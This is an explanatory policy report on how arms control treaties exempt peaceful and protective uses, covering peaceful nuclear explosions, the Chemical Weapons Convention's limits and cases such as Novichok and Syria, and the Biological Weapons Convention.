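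The most promising use was extracting natural gas. Three tests in New Mexico and Colorado increased the flow from poor gas fields, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. By 1974 this work had cost about $82 million, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15% to 40% of that. Engineers were also learning to fracture rock with high-pressure fluid, without nuclear explosives. Congress and the public had little enthusiasm left, and the programme ended in 1975.

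The Soviet Union began by denouncing Plowshare. In 1958 its delegate to a Geneva conference, Vasiliy Emelyanov, called peaceful explosions a "cover" for avoiding a halt to bomb tests. It then started its own programme in 1965 and carried out 122 explosions. Nordyke's figures break down as follows:

| Purpose | Explosions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic study of the Earth's crust | 39 | Wide use and a large body of data |
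| Underground storage | 25 | Wide use, but many salt cavities failed |
| Raising oil and gas output | 21 | Higher output, but no industrial-scale use |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Little prospect of competing with reactors |
| Craters for reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 | One useful lake; the canal project ended |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four wells closed |
| Other | 9 | One or a few trials of each use |

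The lake came from the programme's first explosion, Chagan, in January 1965. A 140-kiloton device in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan made a crater 408 metres wide and 100 metres deep, which filled with meltwater. Farmers were still watering cattle there in the 1990s. About 20% of the radioactivity escaped into the air, and American and Japanese monitors detected some of it over Japan. The spread of debris to Japan was an apparent breach of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible.

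Some Soviet explosions described as peaceful may have had a military purpose. Officials described three large blasts near the Caspian Sea in 1969 and 1970 as experiments in making reservoirs. Russian newspapers later reported that the real aim was to find a site for testing megaton weapons. Nordyke could not confirm this but thought it fitted the history of Soviet testing. Underground weapons tests were legal at the time, so if the reports were right, the peaceful label hid the purpose of the blasts but not a treaty violation.

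### A service without the device

American negotiators proposed Article V to win over reluctant countries, including India, Argentina and Brazil. Argentina and Brazil took more than two decades to join the treaty, and India never has.

The exemption was narrow. The ban in Article II covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so it applies to a party without nuclear weapons even if the device is for peaceful use. Under Article V, a nuclear-weapon state would bring the device, fire it and keep control of it throughout. The customer would get the excavation, at a price that excluded research and development. This arrangement would meet the needs of a country that only wanted a harbour, while giving very little help to one that wanted to learn how to build the explosive.

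The IAEA set up an office for the purpose and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976. The United States studied several projects with other countries, but none went ahead. Sokolski reports that no state ever applied for the service, and that conventional explosives were far cheaper once the cost of cleaning up the radioactive debris was included.

### India's 1974 test

India obtained its explosive through ordinary nuclear trade. In 1956, before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the heavy water for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on both supplies as weak.

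The reactor started up in 1960, and a plant next to it at Trombay, near Bombay, could separate plutonium from the used fuel. In June 1968 visiting Canadian inspectors noticed that some fuel had been irradiated so little that its plutonium would suit a weapon. According to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), they thought India could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year, which would be enough for a first bomb.

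The suppliers objected before the test. The Department of State (1970) wrote in an October 1970 telegram to its embassy in New Delhi that using the plutonium for peaceful explosives would be incompatible with the supply agreements, and asked diplomats to make this clear to India. They did so in November. India replied that it did not intend to build weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

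An American interagency group, in *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (1972), put the chance of an Indian nuclear test over the next several years at about even and predicted that India would call it peaceful. The group considered offering India an explosion service like the one in Article V, but doubted that India would accept if this meant giving up its own device. Such an offer should have been attractive if India's main aim had been digging.

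India exploded its device under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974 and described the test as an experiment in fracturing rock and containing radioactivity. It had earlier told IAEA meetings that it was interested in using explosions to mine copper, but Nordyke found no evidence that it pursued this over the next two decades. In a 2006 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that India now admitted it had tested a weapon design.

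Even so, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974), written a month after the test, concluded that India was considering military uses but had not firmly committed to them.

### What "peaceful purposes" covered

India was not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could not breach Article II or claim anything under Article V. The Soviet Union did not need Article V to set off explosions at home. Sokolski writes that many suspected India and Russia of using Article V as a cover for weapons tests, which obscures both facts. The agreements that failed in 1974 were the ones India had made with Canada and the United States.

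India argued that it had promised to use the reactor and heavy water peacefully, that an explosion to study mining was peaceful, and that nothing in the promise excluded explosions. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which India had joined, allowed underground explosions. India could also point out that both superpowers had their own peaceful explosion programmes.

The United States answered that the technology of a peaceful nuclear explosive is indistinguishable from that of a weapon, so making one cannot count as a peaceful use. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of India's test, Schneider (1974) recalled the 1970 warning and acknowledged that India disagreed with the American reading. He added that India had spoken openly of studying nuclear explosives, and he found "no dissimulation here".

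The American answer is right about the physics but weaker as an interpretation of the 1956 promise, because the United States did not put that interpretation in writing until 14 years later, during Plowshare. One party cannot normally narrow an agreement by sending the other a letter. The suppliers' main mistake was to accept the words "peaceful purposes" without saying whether they included explosions.

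After the test, Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took over as supplier. France's atomic energy commission sent its Indian counterpart a congratulatory telegram while the French foreign ministry began renegotiating contracts, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. India lost much of the foreign help its civilian programme relied on, but it kept the reactor running until 2010.

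### How governments closed the gap

Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, require a buyer to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device, even one it calls peaceful.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made a similar promise a condition of American nuclear exports. It also required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, and provided for cutting off any that exploded a nuclear device. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* traces the law to anger in Congress over the American heavy water in CIRUS. These rules outlasted the punishment of India, which the suppliers exempted in 2008 from their own requirement for full inspection.

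In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either could have evaded the limit by calling a larger test peaceful. The United States wanted the same limit for peaceful explosions. The Soviet Union wanted no limit on them, or one of 400 to 600 kilotons, so that it could use them to dig a canal to carry water from the Pechora River towards the Caspian Sea.

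The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 set the limit at 150 kilotons for a single explosion and 1,500 for a group. The Panama canal would have needed at least 800 explosions under the single-explosion limit instead of 250. If a group exceeded 150 kilotons in total, the other side could place instruments nearby to measure each blast. Neither country carried out a peaceful explosion large enough for the other side to send observers.

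A complete test ban would have to prohibit even small peaceful explosions, because the country that fired one could learn something about weapons that the others could not. During talks in 1977 the chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, suggested three solutions: each country could use the other's devices, each could show the other its designs, or the two could build the devices together. The Americans showed little interest. On 2 November Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted. The talks failed for other reasons, and the Soviet programme continued.

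China raised the issue again in the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It had never shown any interest in peaceful explosions, but from 1994 it insisted on an exemption for them. In June 1996 it settled for a promise that a later conference would reconsider the question.

The resulting clause is very hard to use. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but ten years after it enters into force, a review conference may consider allowing peaceful ones underground if a party asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus and then recommend an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". Any party could also block the amendment itself.

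However, the treaty is not in force, because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and India, have not done so. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* accordingly describes the ban as still in the future. For the nuclear-weapon states, the exemption is closed more in practice than in law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's parties did agree in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of the test ban, which left the article with almost no effect, although its text did not change.

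### Why this exemption could be closed

Two explanations stand out. The permitted device was the same object as the forbidden one, and the expected benefits did not arrive.

There is plenty of evidence for the first. A nuclear explosive made for civilian work is still a bomb, and developing it takes a weapon designer's skills. This was true even of the special explosives that American and Soviet designers made for civilian use, such as one less than 20 centimetres wide that produced very little tritium. The Atomic Energy Commission initially kept Plowshare secret because civilian and weapon designs were so similar. According to the Department of Energy's descriptions, 15 of the 27 Plowshare tests were for developing devices. Inspectors could not stop designers from learning from an explosion, even though they could measure its size.

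But this does not explain the timing. Emelyanov made the same objection in 1958, ten years before governments signed a treaty containing Article V. Those governments wanted the exemption even though they knew the device was a bomb.

Disappointment with Plowshare better explains why the United States changed its mind. The programme had lost its industrial and political support by the mid-1970s, so American negotiators gave up little by opposing an exemption. James Schlesinger, who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, saw why the economics would not improve. Nuclear explosions could matter to an economy only if companies used them at a great many sites, and people living near each site would not accept the risk of radioactivity.

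Soviet engineers, by contrast, had found uses they valued, and their programme was busy when Brezhnev offered to suspend it. It finally stopped because the Soviet Union halted weapons tests in 1989 and applied the halt to peaceful explosions as well. The similarity between the device and the bomb mattered more in this case than any lack of benefits, because a test ban that exempted Soviet peaceful explosions would not have been credible.

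Governments have kept enrichment despite the danger, so the danger was probably not enough by itself to close the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. It also helped that only two countries had ever run a programme of such explosions and that no large industry depended on them.

Sokolski goes further, arguing that if governments could reinterpret Article V once its benefits proved worthless, they could narrow the right to make fuel under Article IV in the same way. The precedent does show that governments can narrow a treaty right without amending the treaty. But hardly anyone still wanted peaceful explosions by 1996, whereas many governments still want the option of making fuel.

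## Permitted purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, with numerical limits on the most dangerous ones. These exemptions are more limited than the open-ended right to civilian nuclear technology, but they remain in force, whereas governments closed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.

The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). A party may now lawfully hold a nerve agent only for a permitted purpose or in old munitions awaiting destruction.

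### How Article II works

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. It treats such a chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The drafters adapted this rule, called the general purpose criterion, from the Biological Weapons Convention.

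The permitted purposes fall into four groups:

- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A permitted purpose does not justify every type of chemical. A farm that kept even a small amount of sarin to kill insects would break the rule, since ordinary pesticides work.

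Article II also covers shells and other devices specifically designed to spread poison, and for these devices it makes no exception for permitted purposes. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs some of the agent but does not need a shell to deliver it, so finding such shells is strong evidence of intent.

Chlorine shows why the drafters did not simply list forbidden substances. Industry produces and uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, and no inspectorate could track it all. Under the general purpose criterion, a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone drops it on a town.

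### What states declare and inspectors visit

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and how often inspectors visit. As the annex containing them states, the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential to become weapons, and little other use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals, such as the ink solvent thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. One is phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now used to make plastics. Inspectors may also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

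A government reports almost everything it does with Schedule 1 chemicals, including storage. For Schedule 2 it reports production, processing, consumption and trade, and for Schedule 3 only production and trade. The OPCW's figures for 2024 show how much the chance of inspection varies:

| Type of site | Declarable sites | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
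| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

At that rate, inspectors would visit a Schedule 1 facility every two or three years and a Schedule 3 plant about once in 37 years. The most sensitive sites get short notice of a visit, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says a Schedule 1 facility gets at least 24 hours.

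Declarations of transfers between countries also match much better for Schedule 1 chemicals than for Schedules 2 and 3. Governments declared 29 international transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and both sender and receiver reported 28 of them. For Schedules 2 and 3, 807 transfers were large enough to require a declaration, and the sender's and receiver's figures disagreed in 567 cases, or 70%. Most of these mismatches are probably bookkeeping errors, but they would make a small diversion hard to spot.

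### The limits on Schedule 1

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state therefore cannot hold sarin for industry, farming or law enforcement, although these are permitted purposes for less dangerous chemicals.

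The types and amounts must also be strictly limited to what those purposes justify. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year, whether through production, imports or withdrawals from old weapons stocks. The annual limit stops a state from using up a tonne and replacing it several times a year.

Further limits depend on where the work takes place:

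| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit per year | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | All four | The national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

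At the single small-scale facility, the rules also limit each reaction vessel to 100 litres and prohibit production lines set up to run continuously.

Suppose a defence laboratory wants 300 grams of sarin to test gas mask filters. Its purpose is protective, so it meets the first condition. The laboratory must be able to show that the tests require sarin, and about 300 grams of it. The government must check that the new batch will not take the country over either one-tonne limit.

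The laboratory can make the sarin on its own premises only if it is the country's single small-scale facility or its one additional protective facility. Otherwise, it can obtain the sarin from one of those facilities. A new protective facility would have to give the OPCW a technical description 180 days before starting work, and the government would have to declare each year's planned production at least 90 days before that year begins. If the laboratory bought the sarin abroad, both governments would have to notify the OPCW 30 days before the transfer.

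The exemption for amounts below 100 grams does not cover protective work, so even 50 grams of sarin for testing filters would have to come from a declared facility. A university could make 50 grams of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that doctors have used to treat cancer, for medical research without declaring it to the OPCW. The drafters evidently thought a small amount was more dangerous in a military laboratory than in a hospital.

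Governments approve these facilities themselves, without advance approval from an international body. The exemption therefore partly resembles a self-judged permit, but the treaty fixes the maximum amounts and inspectors can check them. At the single small-scale facility, which can make the most, inspectors mainly test the amount. Their stated aim is to confirm that the declared quantities are correct and that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the smaller facilities, they must also check that the quantities fit the needs of the declared purpose.

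### Few users for Schedule 1 research

Judging by public data, the Schedule 1 exemption has stayed narrow. At the end of 2024, 28 facilities in 24 countries were open to inspection. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) lists 27 facilities for 2018 and reports that inspectors had visited only 38 different facilities since 1997. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) again lists 24 countries with activity planned for 2026, including Australia, China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States.

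The OPCW's report on 2024 gives the number of these facilities but not their total output. Under the caps, the 24 countries could hold at most one tonne each, or 24 tonnes between them, about 0.03% of what the eight possessor states once declared. States withdrew 2.9 tonnes from their old weapons stocks for permitted uses, and that figure did not change between 2018 and the end of destruction in 2023.

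The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes Britain's use of the exemption in more detail. Two British organisations declared Schedule 1 work each year until 2009. Since then, only the one at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, has done so, and OPCW inspectors visited it in 2025. British law also requires a licence for work too small to declare internationally. Eleven organisations held one in 2025 for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and two of them could produce the chemicals. The OPCW would not normally inspect those two if they produced less than 100 grams.

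The main gap in the evidence concerns these small laboratories. Nobody publishes a worldwide count, and a country without Britain's licensing system may not know how many it has. But 100 grams a year is a small allowance for anyone who wants a military stockpile, since it would take 10,000 laboratories to make one tonne a year.

The parties have publicly loosened these rules at least once, for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that food laboratories use to test seafood. Waiting 30 days for each transfer was impractical, so anyone sending five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes may now notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

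Low demand for Schedule 1 chemicals has probably helped preserve the limit on them as much as good drafting has. Almost no industry depends on these chemicals, so hardly anyone has reason to lobby for a higher limit.

### Protective research and the Novichok agents

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked at the institute responsible, exposed the programme in the Russian press in 1992. The authorities arrested and prosecuted him for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to the OPCW, but no Novichok agents, and finished destroying the declared stock in 2017.

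In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, sprayed herself in June from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent and died in July. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed this. The OPCW did not say where the agent came from.

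British prosecutors charged three men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Police had found traces of Novichok in the London hotel room where two of them stayed. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in samples taken from him in Berlin. The OPCW's tests also found a nerve agent, which resembled chemicals on Schedule 1 but was not listed there.

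Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. It says that it had no programme called Novichok, that it has destroyed all its chemical weapons, and that Russian doctors found no poison in Navalny. It also points out that Western countries have studied such agents. The Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said in 2018 that a Czech military laboratory had made and destroyed a small amount of a related agent in 2017.

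The last point has some force, because a defence laboratory may lawfully make a small amount of a new agent to learn how to detect it. Identifying the poison therefore does not by itself prove who used it, and the case against Russia over the Salisbury poisoning also depends on the suspects' movements and the hotel room. But Russia prosecuted a man for revealing the Soviet programme, which makes it hard to believe that the programme never existed.

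There is no public evidence that Russia used the protective exemption as cover. Russia denies making these agents at all, so it never argued that it had made them to test masks or antidotes. If Western governments are right about the poisonings, Russia kept or made a chemical weapon in secret, which would have been a breach even if the convention had no protective exemption.

The Novichok agents exposed a weakness in the rules for protective work. They were not on any schedule in 2018, so a military laboratory could make small amounts without declaring a Schedule 1 facility. The laboratory still needed a permitted purpose, but inspectors had no routine way to check that it had one. The convention requires each country to report annually on its programme for protection against chemical weapons, but this is a much weaker check than an inspection.

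The parties responded in 2019 by adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. This was the first amendment to the lists, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Russia proposed some of the additions. Since the change took effect in June 2020, any party that makes a listed Novichok agent for protection has had to do so at a declared facility, whatever the amount. Russia is not among the 24 countries that declared such facilities for 2026. If inspectors found a Russian defence laboratory making even one gram of a listed agent, they could establish a breach without proving what the agent was for.

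The agent in the Navalny case shows the limits of this remedy, because chemists can alter a molecule so that it falls outside a list. The general purpose criterion still prohibits an unlisted agent if its holder intends to poison someone. The Trench notes, however, that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the criterion. If the schedules defined chemical weapons, the poison in Navalny's blood would not have been one.

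The one-tonne limit also can do little to prevent assassination. It prevents a country from preparing to use gas on a battlefield, but an assassin needs only a tiny fraction of what a protective laboratory may lawfully hold.

### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The meaning of the law enforcement exemption has caused more disagreement. Most governments wanted their police to keep tear gas. Under the convention, tear gas is a riot control agent, a chemical outside the schedules that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects that soon disappear. Article I prohibits using these agents as a method of warfare. Police may therefore fire tear gas grenades at rioters even though soldiers may not fire the same grenades into an enemy trench.

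Article II permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control. The text does not list the other chemicals that police may use. A state has to declare which riot control agents it holds, but not the quantities, and the OPCW does not routinely inspect the stocks. At the end of 2024, 137 parties had declared that they held riot control agents, compared with 24 that had Schedule 1 facilities.

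Russia tested the wording in October 2002. Chechen militants had taken more than 800 people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre and threatened to blow it up. On the third day of the siege, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol through the building before storming it. They killed all of the roughly 40 attackers. About 130 hostages also died, nearly all from the aerosol and the lack of prompt medical care.

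Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on derivatives of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. British government chemists later found carfentanil and remifentanil, two drugs of that type, in samples from survivors. Russia did not tell the doctors treating the hostages what the chemical was.

The operation was arguably lawful under the convention. Freeing hostages from armed militants in one's own capital is law enforcement on any ordinary reading, and neither drug was listed in the convention's schedules. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that the decision to use the gas did not breach the right to life, but that the badly planned rescue did. However, the court applied human rights law and did not decide what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

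The counterargument is that a drug that stops people breathing is hard to justify, in type or quantity, as a means of saving them, because nobody can control the dose each person inhales in a crowded theatre. The convention's reporting rules also did not cover the drugs, because they were neither scheduled chemicals nor riot control agents, whose effects must disappear quickly. A government could develop them for the police without telling anyone, and its armed forces would then have a working method for attacking people with drugs.

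The parties took 19 years to respond. In December 2021 they adopted a decision, promoted by Australia, Switzerland and the United States, stating that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia voted against. The decision applies only to aerosols, so it does not affect injected drugs such as those some American states use for executions.

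The decision narrowed the exemption without changing the treaty's text, much as the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with peaceful explosions in 2000, though they acted by consensus. Under the general law of treaties, an agreed interpretation needs the agreement of the parties, so Russia can argue that a majority vote does not bind it. The decision still makes a repeat of the theatre operation harder to justify, because a government could no longer claim that the meaning of the words was unsettled.

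### Tear gas in Ukraine

The distinction between policing and war has been tested further in Ukraine. After an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, close to the front line, Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help and supplied a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW's team interviewed witnesses and checked that the records of who had handled the samples were complete. Two laboratories independently found CS, a common tear gas, in both the grenade and the soil. In two further reports in 2025, the OPCW said that samples from other incidents also contained CS.

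The OPCW did not say who had used the grenade. The United States had concluded in May 2024 that Russia was using riot control agents as a method of warfare and had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. But in December 2023, a Russian naval infantry brigade wrote on its Telegram channel that it was dropping tear gas grenades on Ukrainian positions.

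Laboratory tests found tear gas in the trench, where it had no plausible law-enforcement purpose. The brigade's post and the intelligence reports indicate that Russia probably used it. Tear gas seldom kills in the open, but it can drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire.

The law-enforcement exemption does not permit the use of tear gas in war, but it does make tear gas easy to obtain. A country that wanted to use nerve agents would need a secret programme, whereas it could buy tear gas from ordinary police suppliers. With no limit on quantity and no inspection of stocks, the ban on wartime use depends almost entirely on how governments respond to violations.

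### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The declaration was incomplete, and under questioning from the OPCW, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six more warfare agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven.

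Syria concealed the missing munitions by leaving them out of its declaration. It did not abuse an exemption by declaring them as supplies for medical research or gas mask tests. A narrower list of permitted purposes would have made no difference, because Syria did not have to give a purpose for munitions it never declared.

A 2018 case in Syria is harder to classify. Inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at a government research centre in Barzah, near Damascus. Such chemicals can have legitimate uses, so its presence did not by itself prove that the centre was making weapons. Six years later, Syria had still not explained the finding to the OPCW's satisfaction.

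Chlorine attacks were a separate violation. Syria could lawfully hold chlorine for purposes such as treating water. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria and Russia said the attack was staged. The criterion made using chlorine as a weapon illegal even though chlorine is on no schedule, but it could not have prevented the attack, because any limit on chlorine low enough to stop a few cylinders would also have shut down waterworks.

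The OPCW does not accept every allegation of chemical weapons use. In 2024 it found too little evidence to conclude that chemical weapons had been used in three reported incidents in Syria in 2017. It also attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to the Islamic State group, which had signed no treaty.

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new authorities have given inspectors much more help. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs from Assad's programme, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Inspectors had been asking questions for more than a decade, but the bombs came to light only after the change of government. The parties had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and in July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on reinstating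 Syria's rights, as the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention's drafters provided for challenge inspections in case a state lied. Any party that suspects a breach can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This power is stronger than any the International Atomic Energy Agency has under its Additional Protocol.

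No party had ever used the Convention's challenge inspection procedure by the end of 2024, and there is no public record of a request since. The OPCW lists 7,030 inspections between 1997 and 2018, none of them a challenge inspection, though its inspectors still train to carry one out.

Governments have several reasons to hesitate to request an inspection. The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which may reveal its intelligence sources. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to some rooms. It can also delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, which is long enough to move a flask, though not to dismantle a factory. If the inspectors then found nothing, the accused state would claim to have been cleared.

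These drawbacks were especially serious in the Novichok cases, where the suspected amounts were tiny. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury instead of challenging Russia to open a laboratory to inspectors. In October 2021, 45 countries used a milder procedure in the convention to formally question Russia about Navalny. Russia replied within the required ten days, but with questions of its own, and admitted nothing.

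## Protective and peaceful research under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the source of the general purpose criterion, exempts much the same kinds of work as the chemical treaty but sets no quantity limits and has no inspectors. It had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Soviet Union, a founding party, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it belonged to the treaty.

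### What Article I allows

Under Article I, a party promises never to develop, make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins if their type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Biological agents are living things or viruses that cause disease, and toxins are poisons of the kind that living things make. Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines. Protective work includes designing masks, air filters and detectors. Tuzmukhamedov (2021) points out in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* that the treaty does not define "peaceful purposes".

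Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. This ban, like the later one on chemical shells, has no exception for protective work.

The wording goes back to a British working paper of August 1968. Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Because most of the microbes that could serve as weapons also had peaceful uses, it suggested banning production on a scale that had no independent peaceful justification. A British draft treaty of July 1969 applied the test to the type of agent as well as the amount, and named prophylactic work as one of the peaceful purposes. Negotiators added the word "protective" in 1971.

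The British proposals were stricter about research than the finished treaty. They would have banned research aimed at producing forbidden agents, and the 1968 paper would have opened suspicious research to international investigation. The United States and the Soviet Union left both ideas out of the identical drafts they presented in August 1971. The treaty bans development but does not mention research, and it does not define the boundary between the two.

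The Convention also sets no numerical limit on how much of an agent a state may hold. A cap would be less useful here than the Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on the most dangerous chemicals, because a laboratory can regrow a living agent from a tiny sample. A government could destroy all but one vial of its stock before an inspection and regrow the rest afterwards.

The Convention has no inspectors. Article V has the parties consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Tuzmukhamedov notes that other arms treaties of the period did provide for verification, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear inspectors. Although the test in Article I is objective in principle, each government decides in practice whether its own work passes, so the exemption operates much like a self-judged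 permit.

### The duty to share

Article X obliges the parties to facilitate exchanges of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins. It resembles the promise of nuclear cooperation in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III forbids the parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A government that receives an order for large fermentation tanks must comply with both articles, but the buyer could use the same tanks to make vaccines or weapons.

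Many exporting countries coordinate their licensing through the Australia Group, an informal group founded in 1985. Some developing countries see its controls as a breach of Article X. No institution can settle the dispute, so each party decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance (*BWC Article X*, 2025). Importers still want a way to challenge refused licences, while exporters want the final decision, according to CBW Events' daily reports from the Geneva negotiations, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

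### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. The next year its leaders secretly ordered an expansion of their biological weapons programme, and by 1974 they had created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for microbiology and medicines. Biopreparat made vaccines and antibiotics, but its institutes also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and its factories kept spare capacity to produce biological agents in wartime.

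*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover. They belonged to Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The Ministry of Defence had five more sites. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, said the organisation had employed more than 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000.

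Alibek had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that used a pesticide manufacturer as cover. By his account, the plant could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent after an order to mobilise. Defectors may exaggerate their own importance, but Kazakhstan let American specialists into the plant in 1995, and they found bunkers for filling weapons and a chamber for testing them. A pesticide business would not need these facilities.

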